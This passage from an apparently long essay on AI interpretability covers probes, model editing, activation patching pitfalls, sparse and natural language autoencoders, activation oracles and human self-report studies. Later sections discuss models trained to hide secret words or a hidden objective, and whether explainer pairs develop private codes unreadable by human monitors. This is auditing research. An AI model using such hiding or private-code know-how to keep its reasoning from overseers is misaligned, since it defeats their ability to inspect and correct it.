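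The internal board also doesn't explain everything the model does. From about halfway through a game, the model often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where probes first find the complete board. It may be using simpler rules that work when few squares are empty. But editing the internal board late in a game still changed the model's moves as expected, so the model probably uses the board as well. There were 0.112 mistakes with the edit, compared with 1.988 without it.

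### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Language models trained on ordinary text are harder to study, because nobody has a complete record of the world that text describes. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing to try to find individual facts in these models. Chalmers describes an example with the model GPT-J, which completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When the researchers corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", the model no longer gives that answer. They then restore the original activations in one place at a time to see which ones bring back "Paris". The final layer at the last token matters most, as expected, because the model is about to write the answer there, but some activations in a middle layer also matter a lot.

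The researchers can then edit the fact by changing weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to another type of language model, explains that the edit treats a matrix of weights W as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is a list of numbers that the model computes for "Eiffel Tower", and W turns it into a value that leads to "Paris". The researchers add a matrix Δ, chosen so that

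(W + Δ)k ≈ v

where v is a value that leads to "Rome". According to Chalmers, the edited model not only says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but also advises people who want to see it to fly there.

But the edit works in only one direction. When the prompt is "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". Meng and colleagues explain that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Chalmers adds that the method seems more sensitive to words than to concepts, since "cheese" and "fromage" have to be treated separately.

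This makes it doubtful that the researchers changed a belief about where the tower is. Dennett's imaginary scientist had a similar problem when he tried to make Tom believe he had a brother in Cleveland without giving him any of the beliefs that go with having one. People recall some things, such as the alphabet, better in one direction, so a one-way memory doesn't prove that no belief is involved. But someone who believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would probably mention it when asked about Rome's towers.

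A more recent experiment edited the structure of a sentence. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, gave a network "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and changed its internal state so that "clever" belonged to the lawyer. The network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Adding up one list of numbers per word can't capture this difference, because the total would be the same for both sentences. McCoy and colleagues instead approximated the network's state with the formula

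W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a list of numbers for a word and rᵢ is a list for its role in the sentence, such as subject or object. The symbol ⊗ means to multiply every number in one list by every number in the other. The formula adds up the results for all the words, and W and b convert the total into a state the network can use. When the researchers replaced the internal states of several large language models with the formula's output, the models' behaviour hardly changed. The formula also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject, even when the examples used to fit it included the word only in other roles.

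McCoy and colleagues' edits depend on how the words fit together, so they come closer to identifying a whole proposition than finding separate concepts such as *kill* and *humans* does. They still don't show whether the model believes the proposition or is only processing a sentence that expresses it.

### Harding's criteria

Harding proposes a test for each of the three criteria for saying that part of a network represents a property:

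- **Information.** A probe must be able to read the property from the activations on inputs that were not in its training data.
- **Use.** The network must use that information for its task. Researchers can remove the information from an activation and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is completing "The man with the children" and strongly prefers "is" to "are". If removing information about whether the subject is singular makes the two equally likely, the model was using it. If the model switches to "was", the edit probably disturbed something else.
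- **Misrepresentation.** It must be possible for the activation to be wrong about the property. Researchers can take a case where the network fails, change the activation to match the truth, and see whether the output improves. Suppose BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. If it accepts the sentence once researchers edit the activation to mark "waltzes" as a noun, it had probably misrepresented the word as a verb.

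An edit to an activation should change only the property it targets. Harding suggests checking this by running probes for other properties before and after the edit, though nobody can check every property. If an edit can't change one property without changing another, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which one the activation represents.

The Othello model easily meets the first criterion. It also seems to meet the second, although the experiments replaced the information about a square instead of removing it. Replacement may be even better evidence that the model uses the information, since its moves followed the new version. The edits probably did little damage to the model's information about the rest of the board, because damage would have caused mistakes in the predicted moves.

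The third criterion is harder to judge because Harding's test requires a mistake the model made by itself. After an edit, the model has the board wrong and predicts moves that would be illegal in the real game, but researchers caused that error. The championship version would be a good subject, since about one in 20 of its top predictions is illegal. Researchers could look for positions where the probe finds a wrong disc, correct the disc and check whether the next prediction is legal. If it is, the model had probably misrepresented the board.

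A mistake by the Othello model is easier to define than a mistake by a frog. Training rewarded the model for predicting legal moves, and which moves are legal depends on where the discs are, so a state that gets a disc wrong isn't doing what training shaped it to do. But it's less clear that the state represents discs, because people could play the same game with coins, using heads for black and tails for white, and produce the same lists of moves. Harding's criteria don't settle this, because the researcher chooses the task and the property before applying them.

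### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An intervention can also produce the expected change by a route the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies this problem in activation patching. In this technique, researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save an activation, and copy it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied activation matters for the answer.

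Researchers often copy only one direction in the activation. If A is the run they copy from, B is the run they copy into, and **v** is the direction, with length 1, then

patched activation = activation in B + (p_A − p_B)**v**

where p_A and p_B measure how far each original activation lies along **v**.

The dog detector shows what can go wrong. Suppose it has a third number, h₃, which is 0 for every picture, and its output is now 5 × h₁ + 0 × h₂ + 5 × h₃. Makelov and colleagues would call h₃ dormant, since it could affect the output but normally doesn't. For a picture without a dog, all three numbers are 0. If a researcher copies in h₂ and h₃ from a picture with a dog, where they are 4 and 0, the output stays at 0. But if the researcher copies only the direction that gives h₂ and h₃ equal weight, the formula sets both to 2, and the output rises to 10, as it would for a dog.

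The researcher might wrongly conclude that this direction represents dogs. The edit used a difference in h₂, which the output ignores, to switch on h₃, which pictures never switch on. Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in a real model, where the task was to choose the right name to complete a sentence. One direction in a layer seemed to encode the position of the names, even though earlier research had found that the layer contributed very little to the task.

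The same problem affects the Eiffel Tower experiment. Makelov and colleagues show that copying along one direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight edit that Meng and colleagues used. Such an edit could therefore succeed by activating a normally inactive pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This may explain why Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that these edits can work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Making the model place the tower in Rome shows that researchers can control the answer from the edited layer, but not that the model stores the original fact there.

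Makelov and colleagues don't reject the technique. They found another direction on the same naming task, in the activations that pass from layer to layer, and confirmed with further experiments that the model relies on it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway explanation. They propose comparing the effect of copying part of an activation with that of copying all of it. In the dog detector, copying both h₂ and h₃ has no effect, but copying only the misleading direction adds 10 to the output. Copying only the direction at right angles to it subtracts 10, because this sets h₃ to −2. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

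Methods that search for the part with the largest effect tend to find parts like this. On one benchmark, a widely used search method typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the search to match the network's own effect instead of maximizing the effect. A large effect may therefore reflect the search method more than the network.

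The Othello edits are less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers found them by matching the board, not by rewarding changes in the model's moves. They chose which layers to edit by comparing results, but that left them much less freedom than searching for a direction would have.

### Several explanations for the same network

Even if an edit has a real effect, more than one explanation may fit the result. Suppose a network reports whether exactly one of two switches is on. It might work out whether at least one is on and whether both are, then answer yes if the first is true and the second is false. Or it might work out whether only the left switch is on and whether only the right one is, then answer yes if either is true. Both procedures always give the same answer, but they use different intermediate steps. Experimenters could easily tell the procedures apart if they knew which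 internal state stood for "both are on". But they usually have to look for that state, and what they find depends partly on which procedure they have in mind.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks that computed simple logical functions, like the one with the switches, and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. Some researchers first find a part of a network that reproduces its behaviour and then interpret that part. Méloux and colleagues found that several parts could reproduce the behaviour, and that a single part could have several interpretations. Other researchers start with a procedure and look for internal states that carry it out. This approach didn't give a unique answer either, because several procedures passed the intervention tests and one procedure could fit different sets of states.

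These networks were tiny, and a harder task might rule out more explanations. But a larger network also offers more places to find an explanation, so size may not help. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict and control a network. That is reasonable for many purposes, but two explanations that predict equally well may still differ on what the network represents between input and output.

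### Matching any network to any algorithm

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. They usually require this mapping to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm, and every intervention will then seem to confirm the match.

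Suppose the network with the switches has one hidden number, which is 0 if both switches are off, 1 if only the left is on, 2 if only the right is on and 3 if both are on. The network outputs yes if the number is between 0.5 and 2.5. Someone who favours the first procedure could say that 1 and 2 mean "at least one is on, but not both", and 3 means "both are on". To change "not both" to "both", they replace 1 with 3, and the output changes from yes to no, as it should if the network follows the procedure. They also need a number for the impossible combination in which "both are on" is true but "at least one is on" is false. The procedure gives no in that case, so they can pick any spare number for which the network outputs no, such as 7.

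Someone who favours the second procedure could say that 1 means "only the left", 2 means "only the right", and 0 and 3 mean neither of these. The procedure says yes to the impossible combination of "only the left" and "only the right", so they pick 1.5 to represent it. Every intervention then agrees with the second procedure too. Both people agree about what the network does when the number changes, but each has chosen meanings for the numbers that fit their own procedure.

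Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in language models. Using models with random weights and a flexible enough mapping, they got a perfect score on a task like the one with names. These models couldn't do the task, so the score must have come from the mapping.

An unrestricted mapping between a system's activity and a program resembles Searle's example of a wall running WordStar, because the observer chooses which physical states count as which steps of the program. Interventions can fail to expose a false match under such a mapping, even though they test what would happen under other conditions, as Chalmers's answer to Putnam's rock requires. The observer also decides what counts as changing a step, and can choose an activation that gives the answer they need.

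Restrictions on the mapping can prevent this. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require it to come from a set of simple functions specified in advance, such as linear functions or ones that read a single unit. Suppose a mapping for the switches may only check whether the hidden number is above some cutoff. The second procedure fails, because no cutoff separates 1 from all of 0, 2 and 3. The first procedure works for reading the number, since "at least one" means above 0.5 and "both" means above 2.5. But it fails for editing the number, because no number can be above 2.5 without also being above 0.5. Chalmers's answer to the rock would require the two steps to vary separately, but they can't, and this network just checks whether a number is in a certain range.

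As with probes, researchers should also test the mapping on new inputs and try the same kind of mapping on an untrained network. It should do much worse on the untrained network, as the Othello probes did.

Requiring the mapping to be linear has drawbacks. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. The requirement also assumes that networks represent things linearly. If Li and colleagues had used only linear probes for black and white discs, they might have concluded that the Othello model had no accurate representation of the board. Yet without such an assumption, researchers have no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping can be, which is the dilemma Sutter and colleagues describe.

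Harding suggests allowing only mappings that could plausibly stand in for how the rest of the network reads the activation. This limit is less arbitrary because what later layers can extract doesn't depend on the observer. It excludes very little in an early layer, because the many layers after it can do complicated calculations, but it is much stricter near the output, where few steps remain.

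## Translating activations into words without a list of expected answers

To train a probe or test an edit, researchers must first think of a property to look for, such as whether a statement is true or which player's disc is on a square. They will miss anything the network represents that they haven't thought of. Several newer methods instead generate a description directly from the activation.

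### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after converting it into an internal code. A sparse autoencoder has room in its code for a great many items, but it pays a penalty for using more than a few of them at once. When researchers train one on a language model's activations, it learns a dictionary of directions, usually called features, and rewrites each activation h as

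ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction from the dictionary, each f is a number (0 or more) for how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant list of numbers. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the penalty, weighted by λ. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers, because researchers suspect that models represent more features than that and that these features overlap.

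Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this loss does not reward features for being understandable to people. A person or a language model labels each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it was most active and writing down what they have in common. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was most active on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to the bridge's name in other languages and to photographs of the bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

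Editing a feature gives better evidence for its label than listing the texts that activate it, since the same texts may fit several labels. If a feature is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso, it might stand for Texas or for large cities in the southern United States. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues tested a label of this kind by asking Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the "Texas" feature with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which fits the label "Texas" much better than "southern city".

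Such experiments take a lot of work, and a large model may have millions of features, so researchers often check a label by testing how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts. As Šekrst and Geld note, the OpenAI researchers who automated this check acknowledged that it can't distinguish what a feature does from something that merely correlates with it. A label could pass the check and still fail to predict the feature's activity on a different kind of text.

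### A description that can be turned back into numbers

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary English. Their method uses two more copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, with the activation in place of one token, and writes four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description and produces a list of numbers as long as the original activation.

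If h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction, then

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers scale all activations to length 1 first. They report the result as the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

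The two copies learn together. Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights directly to bring its output closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Joint training doesn't work if the verbaliser and reconstructor both start as plain copies of the model. The verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list the four or five things a language model would most need to be "thinking about" at that point. They trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Joint training, with a penalty to keep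 the verbaliser close to its initial style, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

Nobody has to say in advance what an activation represents, but the verbaliser first learns to imitate one model's guesses about what another model is representing internally. The prompt for those guesses suggested what to look for, such as genre, grammar and expected next words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

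Five tests with known answers showed that the descriptions became more informative during training, though some gains were small. Accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests show that the verbaliser extracts information from activations, but not that it is needed to obtain that information.

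A better argument for the method is that it can find things nobody was looking for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then suspected the training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. Researchers would be unlikely to train a probe in advance to detect "this user is secretly Russian".

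The descriptions take a lot of compute to generate, at about 500 tokens for one activation. Each verbaliser in the study also reads only one layer, so even a full set of descriptions would leave out whatever the model represents in other layers.

### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by editing them. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit.

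The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. This gave a direction Δ, which they added to the model's real activation at the line break:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When α, which sets the strength of the push, was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in the smaller Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

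Dennett thought that anyone who could read brain writing should be able to write some, and this comes fairly close. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push may have made that word more likely without changing a plan.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's descriptions and pushed the activation in the corresponding direction. Odd answers became much more common, even though the edit never named odd numbers as the desired output.

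Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same result would follow if the state represented the instructions or was only a tendency towards certain outputs. The result is also fragile, because the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

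### Details that aren't in the text

The descriptions often include false claims about what the model was reading. In an example from Anthropic, one quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model pick out checkable claims and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions for neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes and look for other evidence before relying on them.

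Researchers can catch a false quotation by checking it against the text, but they have no similar record for checking a claim that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects something about the user, and these claims are the reason to use the method.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though false claims shouldn't help reconstruct the activation. When they deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim increased the error more than losing a false one, but only on average. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the standard training method made the descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour, but also added more details that the text didn't support.

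Šekrst and Geld argue that this follows from what the loss rewards. Suppose a description has two parts: the state occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the first part alone, so the second could be false without increasing the loss. If the verbaliser had instead written that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the loss would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

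In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested a published verbaliser, which describes activations in words, and a reconstructor, which rebuilds the activations from those descriptions. Both were made for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. The original descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced individual claims in the descriptions with false alternatives, which made a noticeable difference for only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 claims. The real share is probably higher, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Rewording a description barely affected the score, but hiding its content words lowered it drastically, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the gist.

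Some of the details may not be in the activation. Dingeto found that probes were about a third as accurate for specific facts as for the general topic. A language model that receives only the gist of a passage may add plausible details, as language models usually do.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. For each of nearly a hundred real conversations, a model wrote short true accounts, then wrote up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims. Another language model had to pick the true account using only the verbaliser's description. The baseline was its score when given a description of the wrong conversation. For Qwen, the right description closed 12 per cent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, and for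 Google's Gemma-3-12B it closed about 25 per cent. Reading the conversation itself closed nearly all of the gap. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from.

A second test concerned the model's own processing. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and Denamganaï ran the same questions without it to find out when the hint had changed the answer. A probe, an older method, could detect this change from the activation, but the verbaliser's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

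### Could the two halves develop a private code?

The loss also doesn't require the words to have their usual meanings. Denamganaï proves this with a simple argument. Take any verbaliser V and reconstructor R, and let σ be a rule that swaps words consistently, for example "rabbit" for "mouse" and the reverse. Apply the swap to everything V writes, and have R undo it before reading. Then

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

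where ∘ means "applied to the output of". The reconstruction is the same as before, so the score is too, but a person who reads the description will think about the wrong animal. Quine's translators could offset a change in one translation with a change in another in much the same way. No score based only on reconstruction can therefore guarantee that a human reader will understand the descriptions correctly.

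The proof doesn't show that training produces such codes. In some of Anthropic's early runs without the initial summaries, the descriptions did become garbled while the variance explained kept rising. With the summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes would disrupt a code that depended on exact wording, but the score fell only slightly. They still think that enough training would probably produce a code.

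Dingeto found codes in a much smaller setting. He generated stories and marketplace scenes from fixed templates, so he knew their true content, and trained a verbaliser and reconstructor on activations from a small model. In all five standard runs, the pair came to rely on false wording. In one case, the wording concerned a fact that the model hadn't yet processed, so the activation couldn't have contained it. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that hadn't been trained with that verbaliser, the true claims still helped reconstruction but the false wording mostly didn't, apparently because its meaning was specific to the original pair.

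Denamganaï made a similar substitution with the published models. Gemma's reconstructor did as well with the Qwen verbaliser's descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor did, which is evidence against a private code between the Qwen pair. Gemma's reconstructor had an advantage with the Gemma verbaliser's descriptions, but it disappeared, and even reversed, when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts. Both verbalisers did badly at separating true accounts from false ones, so private codes can't be the main reason for the poor results.

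The summaries used at the start of training seem to matter more. Denamganaï reports an experiment in which Zhang and Turner began training with deliberately implausible descriptions. The finished system explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the standard one. Judges found only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the standard version, which is also low. Descriptions that were almost all implausible therefore reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the standard ones, so readers can't take the score as a measure of truth.

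Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. In the artificial scenes, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly and the codes vanished. In a small pretrained model, a new verbaliser stated the facts correctly less than half the time, though probes read them reliably. The remedy also requires somebody to choose the facts beforehand, which removes the method's main advantage.

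### Activation oracles

Researchers can also put questions to an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about activations from the originals. The oracle receives a prompt with the layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After its second layer, the researchers add an activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

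h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The scaling makes the addition as large as what is already there, whatever layer v came from.

The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers. In some, the original model had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the question was about its tone or behaviour. Others contained yes-or-no questions about a text, or questions about which words came just before or after the activation. A single oracle can take any question, whereas probes need separate training for each property. But someone still has to ask a question, and the question can prompt a wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles of their own and found that rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent. They prefer unprompted descriptions because an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian might just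 guess yes.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on 20 versions of a model, each trained to help users guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method for inspecting the model's internals. On two of three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle also matched or beat the best method that used only the model's text. That method had the model finish a user's message beginning "The secret is".

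### Whose knowledge is it?

The most serious objection to these methods is that a verbaliser's output may reflect the input text or the verbaliser's own knowledge rather than the model being studied. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this on two earlier methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes copies an activation into a model's prompt without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a forerunner of activation oracles, trains a model to answer questions about activations. Li and colleagues use "privileged information" to mean information available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

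Li and colleagues began with a standard test of factual questions, in which the text might mention the United States and the question ask for its currency. With Llama-3.1-8B, LIT answered 64 per cent correctly and Patchscopes 38 per cent. The same model also scored 64 per cent when given the text and the question but no activations. With Ministral-8B, the text alone gave better results than either method. Li and colleagues then trained a model to recover the original text from activations. Answering from the recovered text worked about as well as LIT on most of the questions. A verbaliser could therefore do well on this test by working out what the text said and then using its own general knowledge.

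To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target model on their biographies, including their country and their favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game. The verbaliser hadn't seen these biographies, so it could learn the answers only from the target's activations. In one version, the details fitted the person's name, as if somebody with an Italian-sounding name came from Italy. In another, they shuffled the details between people. In a third, both the people and the details were made up. They also tried teaching the made-up facts to the verbaliser. LIT's accuracy on the six questions was as follows:

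| What the target had learned | What the verbaliser had learned | LIT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit the names | Nothing about these people | 1 to 72% |
| Shuffled details | Nothing about these people | 0 to 8% |
| Made-up details | Nothing about these people | 0% |
| Made-up details | The same kind of facts | 15 to 33% |
| Nothing about these people | Made-up details | 12 to 45% |

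LIT did well only when it could guess the answer from a name or when the verbaliser had itself been trained on the made-up world. In the shuffled version, its answers matched the original details better than the ones the target had learned. The last row is especially problematic because the target had no information about these people. A faithful verbaliser would have scored 0, but this one supplied the answers anyway.

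The zeros are harder to interpret because the activations that LIT received may not have contained the facts, even though the target had learned them. In the version used for the last two rows, a probe trained on the activations scored only 18 to 38 per cent, with at most ten possible answers to each question, so the activations may have held little information about the facts. Even so, if LIT found nothing, its answers should have indicated that, or at least not included details from somewhere else.

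Li and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters and didn't test natural language autoencoders. The secret-word experiments partly answer their objection. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on the original model, before anyone taught that model a secret word, so the oracle couldn't have learned the word in training. It might still have inferred the word from hints in the target's reply. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) makes that less likely. Its oracle named the word 93 per cent of the time when the target gave hints, and still did well when the researchers had the target write something uninformative. It did worse with targets trained to refuse outright. These results suggest that an oracle can, at least sometimes, report something that is in neither the text nor its own weights.

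### An oracle's blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva compared three kinds of oracle on five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book). In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 per cent for those trained on a model with the same secret. They had expected an oracle to do better if it had trained on activations from the model hiding the secret.

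When a target had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model had trouble with "leaf" but could read "moon", and the other oracle showed the reverse. A probe could still detect the difficult word in the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle. Undoing the oracle's training in a group of its middle layers made the word much more likely to appear in the output.

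These oracles all started from the ordinary model, so they hadn't inherited a tendency to hide the word. Perhaps the word was present in every activation they trained on, whatever the question, and so they learned to ignore it. An oracle trained only on one model may be the least likely to report what that model always represents. Whatever the cause, an auditor who got no answer from such an oracle could wrongly conclude that there was nothing to find.

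### Inspection, or testimony by another route?

A verbaliser's description is not the target's testimony in the strict sense used here, because the target doesn't say anything. But the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target, so it learned to talk about beliefs and plans from the same training. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read activations from Llama, it scored between 0 and 20 per cent on the factual questions, while a copy of Llama scored between 41 and 84 per cent. For now, these methods seem to need a verbaliser closely related to the model it reads.

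Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for using a verbaliser instead of questioning the target when it may suspect a test without mentioning it. First, a model answering a follow-up question can look back over the whole conversation and notice things it hadn't put together before, but the researchers want to know what it represented at the time. A verbaliser receives only one activation, so they think it has less opportunity to draw new conclusions. Second, a follow-up question depends on the model's honesty, whereas training rewards the verbaliser for putting as much of the activation as it can into words, so it might report something that the target would hide.

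The point about timing is good, but the invented quotations show that a verbaliser can add a lot to a single activation. Training doesn't obviously reward the verbaliser for deception, but Šekrst and Geld reply that a complete description of which state a model is in may still be wrong about what the state does. People can also be sincere but wrong about their own reasons. The oracles that couldn't read "leaf" show that a verbaliser can leave something out without having been trained to hide it.

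When the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model, it is harder to tell whether a description comes from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights. In Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden objective, the verbaliser began as such a copy, so its weights already contained the knowledge the auditors were looking for. The auditors may not mind where a description came from if it is true of the target. But someone who wants to know what one activation represents needs the description to come from that activation, and a fact already in the verbaliser's weights is poor evidence that it did.

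A natural language autoencoder allows a check that an ordinary self-report doesn't. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing a single claim in a description and running both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score gave no support to that claim, and readers should treat it as a guess. If it does change, researchers can push the target's activation in the corresponding direction and see whether the target behaves as the edited claim predicts, as they did with the rabbit and the mouse. They can do this without trusting the verbaliser or asking the target anything. But the edit won't help them choose between two claims that predict the same change in behaviour, which may be true of a claim that the model "believes" even numbers will be rewarded and a claim that it has merely read so.

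## Evidence from self-report: how far testimony can be trusted

Researchers who doubt a verbaliser's description could ask the system what it is thinking, but this is a useful check only if the system's reports are reliable. Descartes took speech as the only certain sign of thought, and someone who agrees might want to check every other reading against what the system says. Decades before anyone could question a language model, psychologists had found that people are often wrong about themselves.

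### People explaining their own choices

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the early evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. None mentioned position when they explained their choice, and nearly all said no when the researchers asked whether position could have affected it.

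In another study, people who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" became more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand, or because they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the causes of such responses, but offer a plausible theory of why someone would respond that way. When they described some of their experiments to people who hadn't taken part, those people's guesses about what would influence the responses were much like the participants' reports.

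These studies concern people's explanations of why they chose or said something. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a lot about their current thoughts and feelings that no observer knows. A shopper can be wrong about why she prefers the stockings on the right and still correctly report that she prefers them.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they hadn't made. In their 2005 experiment, participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, a failure called choice blindness. Some explained their choice by citing details that only the wrong photograph showed, such as earrings. They may have been describing what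 they liked about the face in front of them, but those details can't have been why they chose the other face.

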